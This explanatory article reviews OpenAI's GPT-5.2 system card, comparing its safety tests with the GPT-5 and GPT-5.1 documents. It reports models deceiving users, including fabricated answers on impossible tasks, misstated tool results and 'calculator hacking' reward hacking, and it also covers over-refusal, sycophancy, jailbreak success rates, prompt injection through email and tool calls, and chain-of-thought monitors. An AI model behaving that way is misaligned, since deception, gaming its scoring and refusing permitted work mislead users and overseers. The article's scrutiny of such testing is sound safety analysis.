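# OpenAI's GPT-5.2 System Card Update of December 2025

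## What did OpenAI publish, how did it differ from the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 documents, and was the release rushed?

GPT-5.2 is a family of large language models that OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released on 11 December 2025 and has since replaced with newer ones. Its three versions were GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model for everyday questions; GPT-5.2 Thinking, which reasoned at length before answering; and GPT-5.2 Pro, a slower, more expensive model for the hardest problems. On the same day, OpenAI published a 26-page safety document, *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

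A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests, its judgment of the risks and its safeguards. It is closer to a manufacturer's test report than to an independent audit, because the developer writes it and chooses most of the tests. Outside organisations sometimes run their own tests, but the developer summarises their findings in the card.

Much of an OpenAI system card usually concerns the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm and deciding which safeguards a model needs. The framework tracks three categories: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to do the research that produces better models. In each category, OpenAI judges whether a model has reached High capability, the level at which it must have specified safeguards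 before release. The level above High is Critical.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes how the company applied this procedure to the first model in the series. OpenAI ran capability tests, and an internal safety advisory group recommended treating GPT-5 Thinking as High in biology and chemistry. Staff then wrote a confidential report on the safeguards, which the group found sufficient. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold and called its decision precautionary. It made the same decision for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and judged the GPT-5.2 models to be below High in the other two categories.

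### The update and its two versions

About eight pages of the GPT-5.2 card cover ordinary safety behaviour. They report tests of forbidden content, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in emails or in the output of software tools), image inputs, factual errors, health advice, deception, help with cyber abuse, performance in other languages, and gender bias. The remaining fifteen or so cover the Preparedness Framework, with four capability tests in biology, three in cybersecurity and four in self-improvement. In the last two categories, the card mainly compares GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model OpenAI released in November.

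The GPT-5.2 card contains little about safeguards. OpenAI calls its safety approach "largely the same" as the one in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 documents and refers readers to them. The GPT-5.1 document refers back to the GPT-5 card in nearly identical words. The GPT-5 card refers readers to the card for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, for its account of how someone might misuse a model to make a biological weapon. Readers have to consult at least two older documents to learn how OpenAI guarded GPT-5.2 against that kind of misuse.

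The phrase "largely the same" refers only to the safeguards. The card doesn't show how much the model itself changed, because its two paragraphs on training repeat those in the GPT-5 card almost word for word. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that when reporters asked what had changed, Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice president of research for training, declined to name methods but mentioned improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. VentureBeat gave the model's knowledge cutoff as 31 August 2025, more than three weeks after GPT-5 came out. GPT-5.2 must therefore have had at least some training on newer data, which makes it more than a minor adjustment of GPT-5.

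The card exists in two versions. The original PDF has the full tables of scores. The web version of the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* is still dated 11 December 2025, but OpenAI added a chapter to it on 24 April 2026, more than four months after the release. The chapter, which is not in the PDF, covers whether a second model can spot misconduct by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning text that GPT-5.2 Thinking writes before an answer. Some of the chapter's results are unfavourable.

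### The missing version

OpenAI introduces two model names in the card, gpt-5.2-instant and gpt-5.2-thinking, and reports tests of those two only. The text never mentions GPT-5.2 Pro.

The card covers only Instant and Thinking, as does the safety section of OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025). The omission of Pro is notable because OpenAI promoted that version most highly. In the post, OpenAI called Pro its "smartest and most trustworthy option for difficult questions" and cited early testing that showed fewer major errors. It charged developers twelve times as much for Pro as for Thinking. On some benchmarks the two scored almost the same, such as GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Pro scored 93.2% and Thinking 92.4%. On others Pro was well ahead. It scored 77.9% against 65.8% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, and it clearly beat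 human professionals in 60.0% of comparisons on a set of office tasks, against 49.8% for Thinking.

OpenAI had addressed this question openly in August. It explained that GPT-5 Pro was GPT-5 Thinking with parallel computation, a setting that uses extra computing power to follow several lines of reasoning at once. OpenAI considered the safety results for Thinking "strong proxies" for Pro and did not repeat those tests. GPT-5 Thinking counted as High in biology with or without parallel computation, but OpenAI still ran the biology tests on Pro because the model was already near the threshold and the extra computation could raise its scores.

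The December card contains neither the argument nor the measurement. The omission probably matters least in biology, where OpenAI already treated GPT-5.2 Thinking as High. It matters more in cybersecurity and self-improvement, where OpenAI concluded that "GPT-5.2 models", in the plural, had no plausible chance of reaching High, but the published evidence comes from Thinking. If Pro gained as much on those tests as it did on web research, the margin would be smaller than the card implies. OpenAI may have tested Pro without publishing the results, or it may still have regarded Thinking as a good proxy. It could have clarified this in one sentence. The most detailed outside review of the release, *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses Pro at some length as a product and goes through the card, but does not mention the omission.

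### Three documents compared

The GPT-5 card set a high standard for outside testing. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 external red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. In one exercise, 25 testers with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement tried to plan violent attacks with GPT-5 Thinking and an older model, o3, without knowing which was which. They rated GPT-5 Thinking safer 65% of the time. Two outside groups spent two weeks on prompt injection and reported 47 findings, ten of them notable. Microsoft's own red team worked for several weeks with more than 70 experts and used automated tools to extend its tests to almost a million hostile conversations. METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, had three weeks with the model.

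OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a short supplement published on 27 October, covers an update to ChatGPT's default model. It introduced two tests that recur in the later cards. The mental health test covers conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and the emotional reliance test covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The metric is not_unsafe, the share of responses that do not break OpenAI's content policy. On mental health, the default model's score rose from 0.273 for the August version to 0.926 for the October version.

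OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), dated 12 November, covered the next flagship release and was much thinner, at four pages. It had no deception tests and only one paragraph on the Preparedness Framework, without scores, in which OpenAI relied on "near-final checkpoints". A checkpoint is a saved state of a model during training, so this wording means OpenAI judged a version slightly different from the one it released.

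| | GPT-5 card (7 August 2025) | GPT-5.1 addendum (12 November 2025) | GPT-5.2 update (11 December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | By far the longest | 4 pages | 26 pages |
| Deception tests | Yes | None | Yes |
| Sycophancy test | Yes | None | None |
| Preparedness results | Full | One paragraph, no scores | Full |
| Outside evaluators | Microsoft, METR, SecureBio, Pattern Labs, Apollo Research and others | None | Irregular, Apollo Research |
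| Pro version | Biology tests; Thinking as proxy for the rest of the safety tests | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The GPT-5.2 update was a clear improvement on the November addendum for GPT-5.1. OpenAI restored the capability results, drew its conclusions on cybersecurity and self-improvement from "final checkpoints", and included work by Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. The update also supplied some of what the addendum had left out, reporting OpenAI's estimate that GPT-5.1 Thinking had been deceptive in 7.7% of a sample of real ChatGPT traffic.

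The GPT-5.2 card reports less safety testing than the GPT-5 card did in August. It has no red-teaming campaign and nothing from METR or Microsoft. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested GPT-5 directly, appears only as a supplier of test questions. Apollo's section gave rates, sample sizes and transcript excerpts in August, but in December it was one paragraph with no numbers. OpenAI had also tested a "helpful-only" GPT-5, a variant trained not to refuse, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. The GPT-5.2 card includes no such variant. It also lacks the early measurements from live traffic on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm that appeared in the four-page GPT-5.1 addendum, though most of those had low statistical confidence.

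The lighter treatment can reasonably be defended, though OpenAI does not make the argument in the card. METR had concluded that GPT-5 Thinking was unlikely to pose the risks it examined, and that this would probably hold for further development up to an improvement about as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking. If GPT-5.2 fell within that margin, there was less need to repeat the whole evaluation. The card does not show that it did, and the new training data and changes in pretraining are reasons to want that evidence.

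It is also safer to compare scores within a single table than across documents. The November addendum gives GPT-5.1 Thinking a perfect 1.000 on personal data, while the December card gives it 0.931. OpenAI says its comparison figures come from the latest version of each older model and that test results vary somewhat from run to run.

### The charge of haste

GPT-5.2 came out 29 days after GPT-5.1, while OpenAI was alarmed about competition. Google had released Gemini 3 in November to wide praise. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff on 1 December, put off other projects to concentrate on ChatGPT, and told staff to expect a new reasoning model the following week. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) quotes the word "surge" from the same memo.

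Two news reports support the charge that OpenAI rushed the release. In The Verge's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*, unnamed sources said that the company had moved the launch from later in December to the 9th under pressure from competitors. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) covered the code red in the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. They reported that some employees had asked for a later date so that the company could improve the model, and that executives overruled them.

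Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, denied that the release was rushed, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). She told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (quoted in Kahn). Max Schwarzer, who led the later stages of training, told VentureBeat and other outlets at the briefing that the company had discussed "this specific week" many months earlier.

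These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Simo's quoted words concern the code red, whereas The Verge's sources blamed competition in general, which had begun to put pressure on OpenAI before Altman wrote the memo. Schwarzer's statement is harder to reconcile with a launch planned for later in the month, though discussing a week is not quite the same as setting a date. No public evidence settles the matter. The code red is also weaker evidence of panic than its name suggests, because OpenAI had declared several before to focus staff on one goal, according to its chief research officer, Mark Chen, in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025).

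OpenAI executives said business customers had been testing the model for "several weeks", and Kahn infers that it was complete before the code red. Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur who reviewed the model, said he had had it since 25 November, six days before the memo and sixteen before the launch. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that the release "wasn't all that rushed". If Shumer's date is right, OpenAI had a working version before the memo of 1 December. This is weaker evidence about safety testing, because the early-access version may not have been the final one and the card doesn't date any of the tests. For GPT-5, OpenAI had at least stated how long several of the outside testers worked.

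A few passages in the card suggest that the launch date was fixed. GPT-5.2 Instant resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-5.1 Instant, and OpenAI attributed part of the drop to faulty grading and part to a real decline on requests for illicit help, "which we will investigate for future updates". It also put off fixing a grading fault in an image test until a later version. Companies often ship products with known defects, and Instant still did better on the jailbreak test than the October version of GPT-5 Instant. But the result is hard to reconcile with Simo's assurance to reporters that "we are improving on pretty much every dimension of safety". That was roughly true of Thinking but not of Instant, which also did slightly worse on emotional reliance, one of Simo's own examples, though the drop was small enough to be noise.

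The Journal report also gives a reason for concern that is largely separate from the launch date. In the memo, Altman asked for "better use of user signals", meaning more training on which answers users prefer. Schechner and colleagues wrote that heavy use of such signals had helped make an earlier model, GPT-4o, sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had tested GPT-5 for sycophancy and published the scores, but the GPT-5.2 card has no such test. The missing test would matter more for later models, because the memo came too late to have shaped GPT-5.2 much, and an informal ranking by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, quoted by Mowshowitz, put GPT-5.2 among the least sycophantic models. Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025), published on launch day, argues that growth and engagement were increasingly taking priority inside the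 company, although its main examples are OpenAI's video app and its plans for adult content, not the testing of GPT-5.2.

Mowshowitz writes that the Journal's account could describe a reckless push, or it could mean that three employees out of 25 wanted more time. If their only worry was that the model could be better, he sees nothing obviously wrong with releasing it in December and improving it in January, when OpenAI planned another release. He sees no sign of recklessness in this case, but if OpenAI makes a habit of monthly releases, he finds it "hard to believe they're giving each model the proper safety attention".

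The documents give that doubt some support. OpenAI published far more about GPT-5.2 than about GPT-5.1, so disclosure did not simply decline, and there is no evidence in the record that it skipped a test to meet the date. But OpenAI published nothing for either later release comparable to the extensive outside work on GPT-5 in August, and each new document relied partly on earlier ones. That is tolerable for one small update, but less so as updates accumulate and the last thorough outside examination gets older.

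## Did GPT-5.2 refuse harmful requests, resist attacks and get facts right?

OpenAI's main evidence on refusals comes from its Production Benchmarks, a private set of difficult conversations modelled on real ChatGPT use. OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly, because those models had nearly perfect scores on its older tests. GPT-5.2 writes a reply to each prompt, and a second AI model checks the reply against OpenAI's content policy. The not_unsafe score is the share of replies that pass this check, so a score of 0.9 means that ten in every hundred fail.

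In its November addendum, OpenAI described these conversations as close to a "worst case". They are typically very long, and their earlier turns contain bad replies from past models, so the new model has to depart from the pattern those replies set. Failure rates in ordinary use are far lower. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated from real traffic that about 0.06% of GPT-5.2 Thinking outputs broke the company's harassment policy, not counting the effect of safeguards outside the model, compared with about 14% on the difficult set.

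### Harmful requests

| Category | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.684 | 0.915 | 0.883 | 0.995 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.785 | 0.955 | 0.945 | 0.938 |
| Self-harm | 0.937 | 0.963 | 0.925 | 0.938 |
| Hate | 0.824 | 0.923 | 0.897 | 0.802 |
| Harassment | 0.749 | 0.859 | 0.836 | 0.770 |
| Illicit requests | 0.856 | 0.953 | 0.853 | 0.827 |
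| Violence | 0.930 | 0.953 | 0.938 | 0.946 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sexual | 0.927 | 0.940 | 0.917 | 0.927 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.935 | 0.970 | 0.957 | 0.935 |
| Personal data | 0.931 | 0.966 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

GPT-5.2 Thinking beat GPT-5.1 Thinking in ten of the eleven categories and tied with it at a perfect score in the other. The largest gain was on mental health, where GPT-5 Thinking had scored 0.466 and GPT-5.1 Thinking 0.684. Failures fell from about 53 in every hundred prompts to 32, and then to fewer than nine with GPT-5.2 Thinking. On emotional reliance, the three models scored 0.812, 0.785 and 0.955, in order of release. The GPT-5 scores come from the November addendum, but the comparison is reasonably safe because both documents give GPT-5.1 Thinking the same scores on these two tests.

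GPT-5.2 Instant's scores rose in five categories, fell in five and stayed the same in one. Its hate score fell from 0.897 to 0.802, which means that failures rose from about 10 to about 20 per hundred difficult prompts. Its harassment score fell from 0.836 to 0.770. OpenAI described both new models as generally "on par with or better than" the old ones and did not comment on these falls. In November, by contrast, it had pointed out a similar fall on harassment and a smaller one on hate for GPT-5.1 Thinking.

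OpenAI reports the scores to three decimal places without sample sizes, which makes them look more precise than they are. The personal-data scores of 1.000, 0.966 and 0.931 correspond to passing 29, 28 and 27 out of 29 prompts. This suggests a set of about 29 prompts, or a small multiple of that, although OpenAI has not confirmed it. If that is right, GPT-5.2 Thinking's gain on personal data may amount to one or two prompts, and GPT-5.1 Thinking's score would have dropped by only two to four prompts between the November and December documents.

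The fall in the hate score from 0.897 to 0.802 is harder to judge without knowing how many prompts were in that set. Chance could just about explain a fall of that size with 100 prompts, but would be an unlikely explanation with 400.

In November 2025, Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, complained that OpenAI gave "vanishingly little detail" about what the benchmark tests beyond the names of its categories. The GPT-5.2 card has no more detail than the document he criticised.

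The tests also change from one card to the next. The November table had 13 rows and the December table had 11, with one row each for illicit requests and self-harm instead of two. The August version of GPT-5 Instant scored 0.507 on emotional reliance in OpenAI's October addendum and 0.688 in the November one. OpenAI wrote in its later card for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex that it was "continually improving" the tests and categories.

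Two system cards from March 2026 provide a partial check, because OpenAI ran GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 side by side on revised tests. GPT-5.2 Thinking's gains appeared again, with a score of 0.979 on hate against 0.841 for GPT-5.1 Thinking. Instant's decline on hate also reappeared in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), where GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.851 and GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.959, so the decline was probably real. Instant's small decline on illicit requests did not reappear. On the revised test for non-violent illicit behaviour, GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.832 and GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.656.

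Mowshowitz argues that once a model mostly scores above 90%, OpenAI should consider the test saturated and move to harder questions. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored above 90% in every category except harassment. The comparison with earlier models is also skewed, because OpenAI picked prompts that those models got wrong. A new model that failed just as often overall, but on different prompts, would still look better.

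A model that refuses everything would also get a perfect score on the not_unsafe metric. OpenAI's launch post listed "over-refusals" among the known issues in ChatGPT, but the card has no general test for them. Mowshowitz cites an outside benchmark, Sansa, that ranked GPT-5.2 Thinking as the most censored model tested, though he had no details of how it works.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 Thinking to help with cybersecurity education while refusing practical guidance for abuse, such as writing malware or stealing passwords. On prompts from real traffic, the share of responses that complied with this policy rose to 0.966, from 0.866 for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.900 for GPT-5 Thinking. On synthetic prompts it reached 0.993. These scores measure the model's willingness to help, not its hacking ability. OpenAI kept the test data separate from the training data, which makes this result more convincing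 than some others in the card. OpenAI also reported some of the downside of refusals in this area. The model's answers became very slightly less concrete on harmless security questions and a little less concrete on risky ones with both legitimate and harmful uses.

### Sexual text and minors

OpenAI found in internal testing that GPT-5.2 Instant refused fewer requests for mature content, specifically sexualised text. To contain this, it added safeguards for adult users in ChatGPT, outside the model, and said its tests suggested they helped. The card mentions these safeguards only for ChatGPT, although OpenAI also sold outside developers access to the Instant model.

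OpenAI says the change did not appear to affect other kinds of disallowed sexual content or content involving minors. Instant's benchmark score on disallowed sexual content rose slightly, which supports the first part of that statement. Its score on sexual content involving minors fell from 0.957 to 0.935, or about two more failures per hundred difficult prompts. That drop could easily be noise, but it does not support the second part.

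OpenAI already restricted violence, gore, viral challenges, extreme beauty standards, and sexual, romantic or violent role play for users it knew to be minors, and it judged that these protections were working well. Minors whose age it did not know were harder to protect. The company was starting to introduce a model that predicts a user's age, so that it could automatically apply the same protections to accounts that seemed to belong to someone under 18. By May 2026, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 Instant described extra protections for users it believed might be under 18 as already in use. In March 2026, however, GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on disallowed sexual content, scoring 0.866 against 0.926.

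### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

OpenAI's jailbreak test adapts StrongReject, an academic benchmark. It inserts a known jailbreak into a prompt from the disallowed-content tests and grades the reply the same way. OpenAI first removed the examples that all its models, including the much older GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.975, up from 0.959. GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.878, down from 0.976, which means about 12 failures per hundred prompts instead of two.

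Mowshowitz attributes the fall to Instant's greater willingness to write sexual text. OpenAI attributed it partly to grading errors and partly to a real decline in Instant's performance on illicit requests. OpenAI's explanation deserves more weight because its staff looked into the errors and Instant's score on disallowed sexual content had not fallen. But OpenAI did not publish how many failures each cause accounted for, and its card for the next Instant model, GPT-5.3, has no jailbreak test.

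A fixed list of known jailbreaks is also a weak guide to what a persistent attacker could do. Mowshowitz noted that a jailbreak by Pliny, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, was already available for GPT-5.2. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* (2025), a quick launch-day test by a security vendor, reported that jailbreak techniques raised the attack success rate from 4.3% to 61.0% in single messages and to 78.5% over several turns.

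OpenAI also ran two tests of prompt injection. One, Agent JSK, put attacks in simulated email connectors, which let a model read a user's mail. The share of attacks that Instant resisted rose from 57.5% in GPT-5.1 to 99.7% in GPT-5.2, and Thinking's share rose from 81.1% to 97.8%. The other test, PlugInject, put attacks in function calls, which models use to operate outside software. Instant's score rose from 0.902 to 0.929, and Thinking's stayed at 0.996.

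The email result is the largest improvement in this part of the card, but both tests are "splits of the data we used for training", so the attacks came from the same collection that OpenAI used to train the models to resist them. OpenAI acknowledged that the scores overstate the models' robustness and do not show how well they handle new attacks.

Mowshowitz disputes OpenAI's claim that the models were "essentially saturating" these tests, because he would want a score of 1.000. That is a fair standard for an assistant that reads a lot of email, since an attacker can send many messages and may need only one to work. He presumes that a sufficiently determined attacker would still succeed. His main question is whether OpenAI had any "held out" attacks, unknown to the people training the model. OpenAI published no test using such attacks for GPT-5.2, and its prompt-injection tests for GPT-5.4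 Thinking in March 2026 still came from training data. The large rise on Agent JSK therefore shows that OpenAI fixed a known weakness, which was worth doing, but gives little idea of how the model would handle a new kind of attack.

### Facts and health advice

To measure hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access checked the replies for errors. OpenAI measured the share of individual claims that were wrong and the share of replies with at least one major error. In the system card, it reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking performed as well as its predecessors or slightly better. In the launch post, OpenAI said that replies with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking.

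According to OpenAI's launch post, 6.1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers contained errors when it could search the web, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, a relative drop of about 30%. Without search, the error rate fell only from 12.7% to 12.0%. OpenAI ran both models at their maximum reasoning effort, but GPT-5.2 had a new, higher setting that GPT-5.1 lacked, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

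The card presents its own results as charts, and the news site Aigazine put numbers to them. It reported major errors in 7.3% of replies from GPT-5 Thinking, 8.8% from GPT-5.1 Thinking and 5.8% from GPT-5.2 Thinking. The GPT-5.1 figure matches the one in the launch post, and the GPT-5.2 figure is slightly lower than the post's. If the GPT-5 figure is also right, GPT-5.1 made major errors more often than GPT-5, and about half of GPT-5.2's improvement over GPT-5.1 reversed that increase.

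OpenAI also reported a hallucination rate below 1% with browsing in five areas, including law, finance and current events. This is presumably the rate for individual claims, because a reply usually contains many claims and is much more likely than a single claim to contain an error.

OpenAI's August 2025 chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, is not comparable with the December figures. It shows GPT-5 Thinking with 4.5% of claims wrong and a major error in 4.8% of replies. Aigazine's December figures for the same model are 1.1% and 7.3%. The share of wrong claims fell while the share of replies with a major error rose, so OpenAI had probably changed the prompts or the grading.

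An independent test gave a less favourable result. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* uses 6,000 questions in six subject areas to measure what a model can recall and whether it declines to answer when it can't. Its index runs from −100 to 100. Correct answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it equally, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. Mowshowitz reported that GPT-5.1 had scored +2 and GPT-5.2 scored −4, and called the drop "not a good place to be regressing".

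GPT-5.2 answered more questions correctly than GPT-5.1, but it guessed far more often when it lacked the answer. In data that Artificial Analysis published by March 2026, GPT-5.2 answered 43.8% of questions correctly at the highest reasoning setting, against 37.6% for GPT-5.1. When it did not give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one 80% of the time, against 51% for GPT-5.1. Out of every hundred questions, GPT-5.2 therefore got about 44 right and 45 wrong, while GPT-5.1 got about 38 right and 32 wrong. The guessing fits the card's finding that GPT-5.2 often invented answers about missing images.

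This result is compatible with OpenAI's. A model that can search has less need to guess, and ordinary ChatGPT questions are probably easier than ones designed to find the limits of a model's knowledge. For a user asking about something obscure without search, the Omniscience result is more relevant. Later models scored much higher on the index. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score, 44, according to Artificial Analysis.

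Health performance hardly changed from GPT-5.1. OpenAI's HealthBench test uses 5,000 conversations between chatbots and consumers or health professionals, each with its own grading criteria. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 63.3%, against 64.0% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. The Thinking score rose from 40.5% to 42.0% on a harder subset, but fell from 96.0% to 94.5% on a version limited to criteria that doctors had agreed on. GPT-5.2 Instant scored slightly lower than GPT-5.1 Instant on all three, and fell most on the hard subset, from 20.8% to 17.2%.

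The March card for GPT-5.3 Instant lists GPT-5.2 Instant at 55.4% on the main test, nearly eight points above the 47.6% in GPT-5.2's own card. OpenAI did not explain the difference, but it may have updated the model in the meantime.

On image inputs, 14 languages and gender bias, OpenAI found that the GPT-5.2 models it tested performed about as well as earlier ones.

### Harder tests in March 2026

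Three months after the release, OpenAI replaced some of its tests to make it harder for a model to pass just by handling a fixed set of prompts. The new tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm use simulated users who pressure the model over a long conversation and adapt to its replies. OpenAI grades every reply instead of only the last. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.975 on mental health and 0.953 on emotional reliance, compared with 0.753 and 0.857 for GPT-5.1 Thinking. GPT-5.2 Instant scored 1.000 on mental health, up from 0.832. These results make it much less likely that the gains reported in December came only from familiarity with one set of conversations.

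OpenAI also replaced the StrongReject test with one based on red-teaming exercises, in which the attacker probes the model, adapts to its replies and escalates over several turns. The score reflects a model's robustness in the worst case. GPT-5.2 Thinking was much more robust than GPT-5.1 Thinking on the new test, and the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 was smaller. On the old test, the two Thinking models had differed by less than two points, so the December card probably understated how much Thinking had improved. OpenAI reported no result on the new test for GPT-5.2 Instant, the version whose resistance to jailbreaks had fallen.

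## Was GPT-5.2 more honest than its predecessors?

In ordinary ChatGPT use, GPT-5.2 Thinking deceived users far less often than GPT-5.1 Thinking. On tasks OpenAI had made impossible to complete, it was less honest than GPT-5.1 on two kinds and about as honest on a third.

OpenAI defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. Examples include inventing a citation, misreporting what a tool returned, sounding surer in the answer than in the reasoning behind it, and claiming to be working in the background when it isn't. A reply can count as deceptive even if the model didn't intend to mislead, but an ordinary factual error doesn't count because it doesn't misrepresent what the model reasoned or did.

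OpenAI measured deception in two ways. The first was to estimate how often users encounter it. Another AI model, called the monitor, read the chain of thought in a large sample of real conversations and flagged deceptive replies.

The second way is to give the model tasks it cannot honestly complete. OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and asked the questions anyway. It also asked questions that required web browsing while the browsing tool returned only errors, and gave the model coding tasks with an obstacle it could not remove. In each case, the model should admit it can't do what the user asked.

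| Deception rate (lower is better) | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts like those that had elicited deception before | – | – | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Missing images, August test | 87% | 9% | – | – |
| Missing images, strict output rules | – | – | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing images, lenient output rules | – | – | 34.1% | 54% |
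| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding jobs | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |

The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from the August card and the rest from the December card. OpenAI published no deception results for GPT-5.2 Instant. In August, OpenAI warned that models without a readable chain of thought may have similar problems, which are much harder to study.

### Real traffic

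A rate of 7.7% is about one reply in 13, and 1.6% is about one in 60. GPT-5.1's rate was higher than that of o3, whose false claims about its own actions were among the problems OpenAI had tried to fix in GPT-5. OpenAI first published GPT-5.1's rate a month after the model's release, because the November addendum had no deception tests. The company did not explain the rise.

One behaviour may account for part of it. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that GPT-5.1 Thinking sometimes used a calculator tool to avoid citing sources, and OpenAI later listed this as a deceptive behaviour in its GPT-5.4 system card. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues use the term "calculator hacking" for when the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. They classify it as reward hacking,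 which means exploiting a flaw in how a model is scored during training. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of that paper, reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study.

OpenAI counted reward hacking as deception in the December card, so the monitor presumably flagged at least some of these cases. But neither the paper nor the summary mentions the 7.7%, and OpenAI did not break it down by type. If calculator hacking explains most of the rise, then most of the later fall came from fixing that one fault. After GPT-5.2's release, Williams and colleagues found calculator hacking in only 11 of every 100,000 replies.

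The comparison with GPT-5 is less certain than it looks in the table. In August, OpenAI tested its monitor on an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations. An estimated 81% of the conversations it flagged were deceptive (its precision), and it caught an estimated 84% of the deceptive ones (its recall). If those values held in real traffic, false alarms and misses would nearly cancel out, and GPT-5's true rate would be about 2.0% instead of 2.1%.

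They may not hold in real traffic, because precision depends on how common deception is in the sample. Honest replies far outnumber deceptive ones in real traffic, so even a low rate of false alarms can account for many of the flags. If the monitor wrongly flagged one honest reply in a hundred, false alarms would make up almost half of GPT-5's 2.1% and more than half of GPT-5.2's 1.6%. OpenAI did not say what share of its test conversations were deceptive.

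The December card has no new precision or recall values, and its samples differ from those used in August. The August figures come from conversations chosen to represent real use, with a near-final version of GPT-5. The December figures come from pre-release A/B tests, in which a company gives different users different versions of a product and compares the results. OpenAI called GPT-5.2's rate "slightly lower" than GPT-5's, but a difference of half a percentage point is too small to rely on under these conditions. The nearly fivefold drop from GPT-5.1 is much more reliable, since OpenAI reported both figures together and says they come from the same kind of traffic.

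Data from after the release also suggest that GPT-5.2's rate was low. Williams and colleagues graded replies from about 200,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2 between 11 December 2025 and 31 January 2026. Per 100,000 replies, they found 268 with fabricated facts, 256 that misrepresented work as complete, 244 that concealed uncertainty and 65 that misstated what tools had done. The total is about 0.9% of replies when calculator hacking, false claims of background work and false claims of real-world experience are included, or less if some replies fell into several categories. The study left out business accounts and conversations with file attachments, and its categories differ somewhat from the December ones, so the 0.9% does not show a further improvement on 1.6%.

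### Impossible tasks

The missing-image result is the worst in the card. With strict output rules, GPT-5.2 made up an answer 88.8% of the time, about as often as o3 had on the August version of the test. OpenAI attributed this partly to prompts such as "Only output an integer", which don't allow a model to say that the image is missing. GPT-5.2 prioritized following the instruction over declining to answer.

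Mowshowitz accepts this explanation. He writes that if someone tells him to output only an integer, he should do that, though ideally the prompt would offer a way to opt out, such as −1. This is a reasonable defence of the model's behaviour on those prompts, and it can account for the gap of about 35 points between GPT-5.2's strict and lenient scores.

Strict instructions can't account for the rise on the lenient prompts, from 34.1% to 54%, because there the model could have said that it saw no image. GPT-5.1 also had almost the same rate under both sets of rules, so strict instructions had not made it noticeably more likely to guess. Some of the deterioration seems to have come before GPT-5.2, since GPT-5 scored 9% in August, although OpenAI did not say how strict that test's prompts were.

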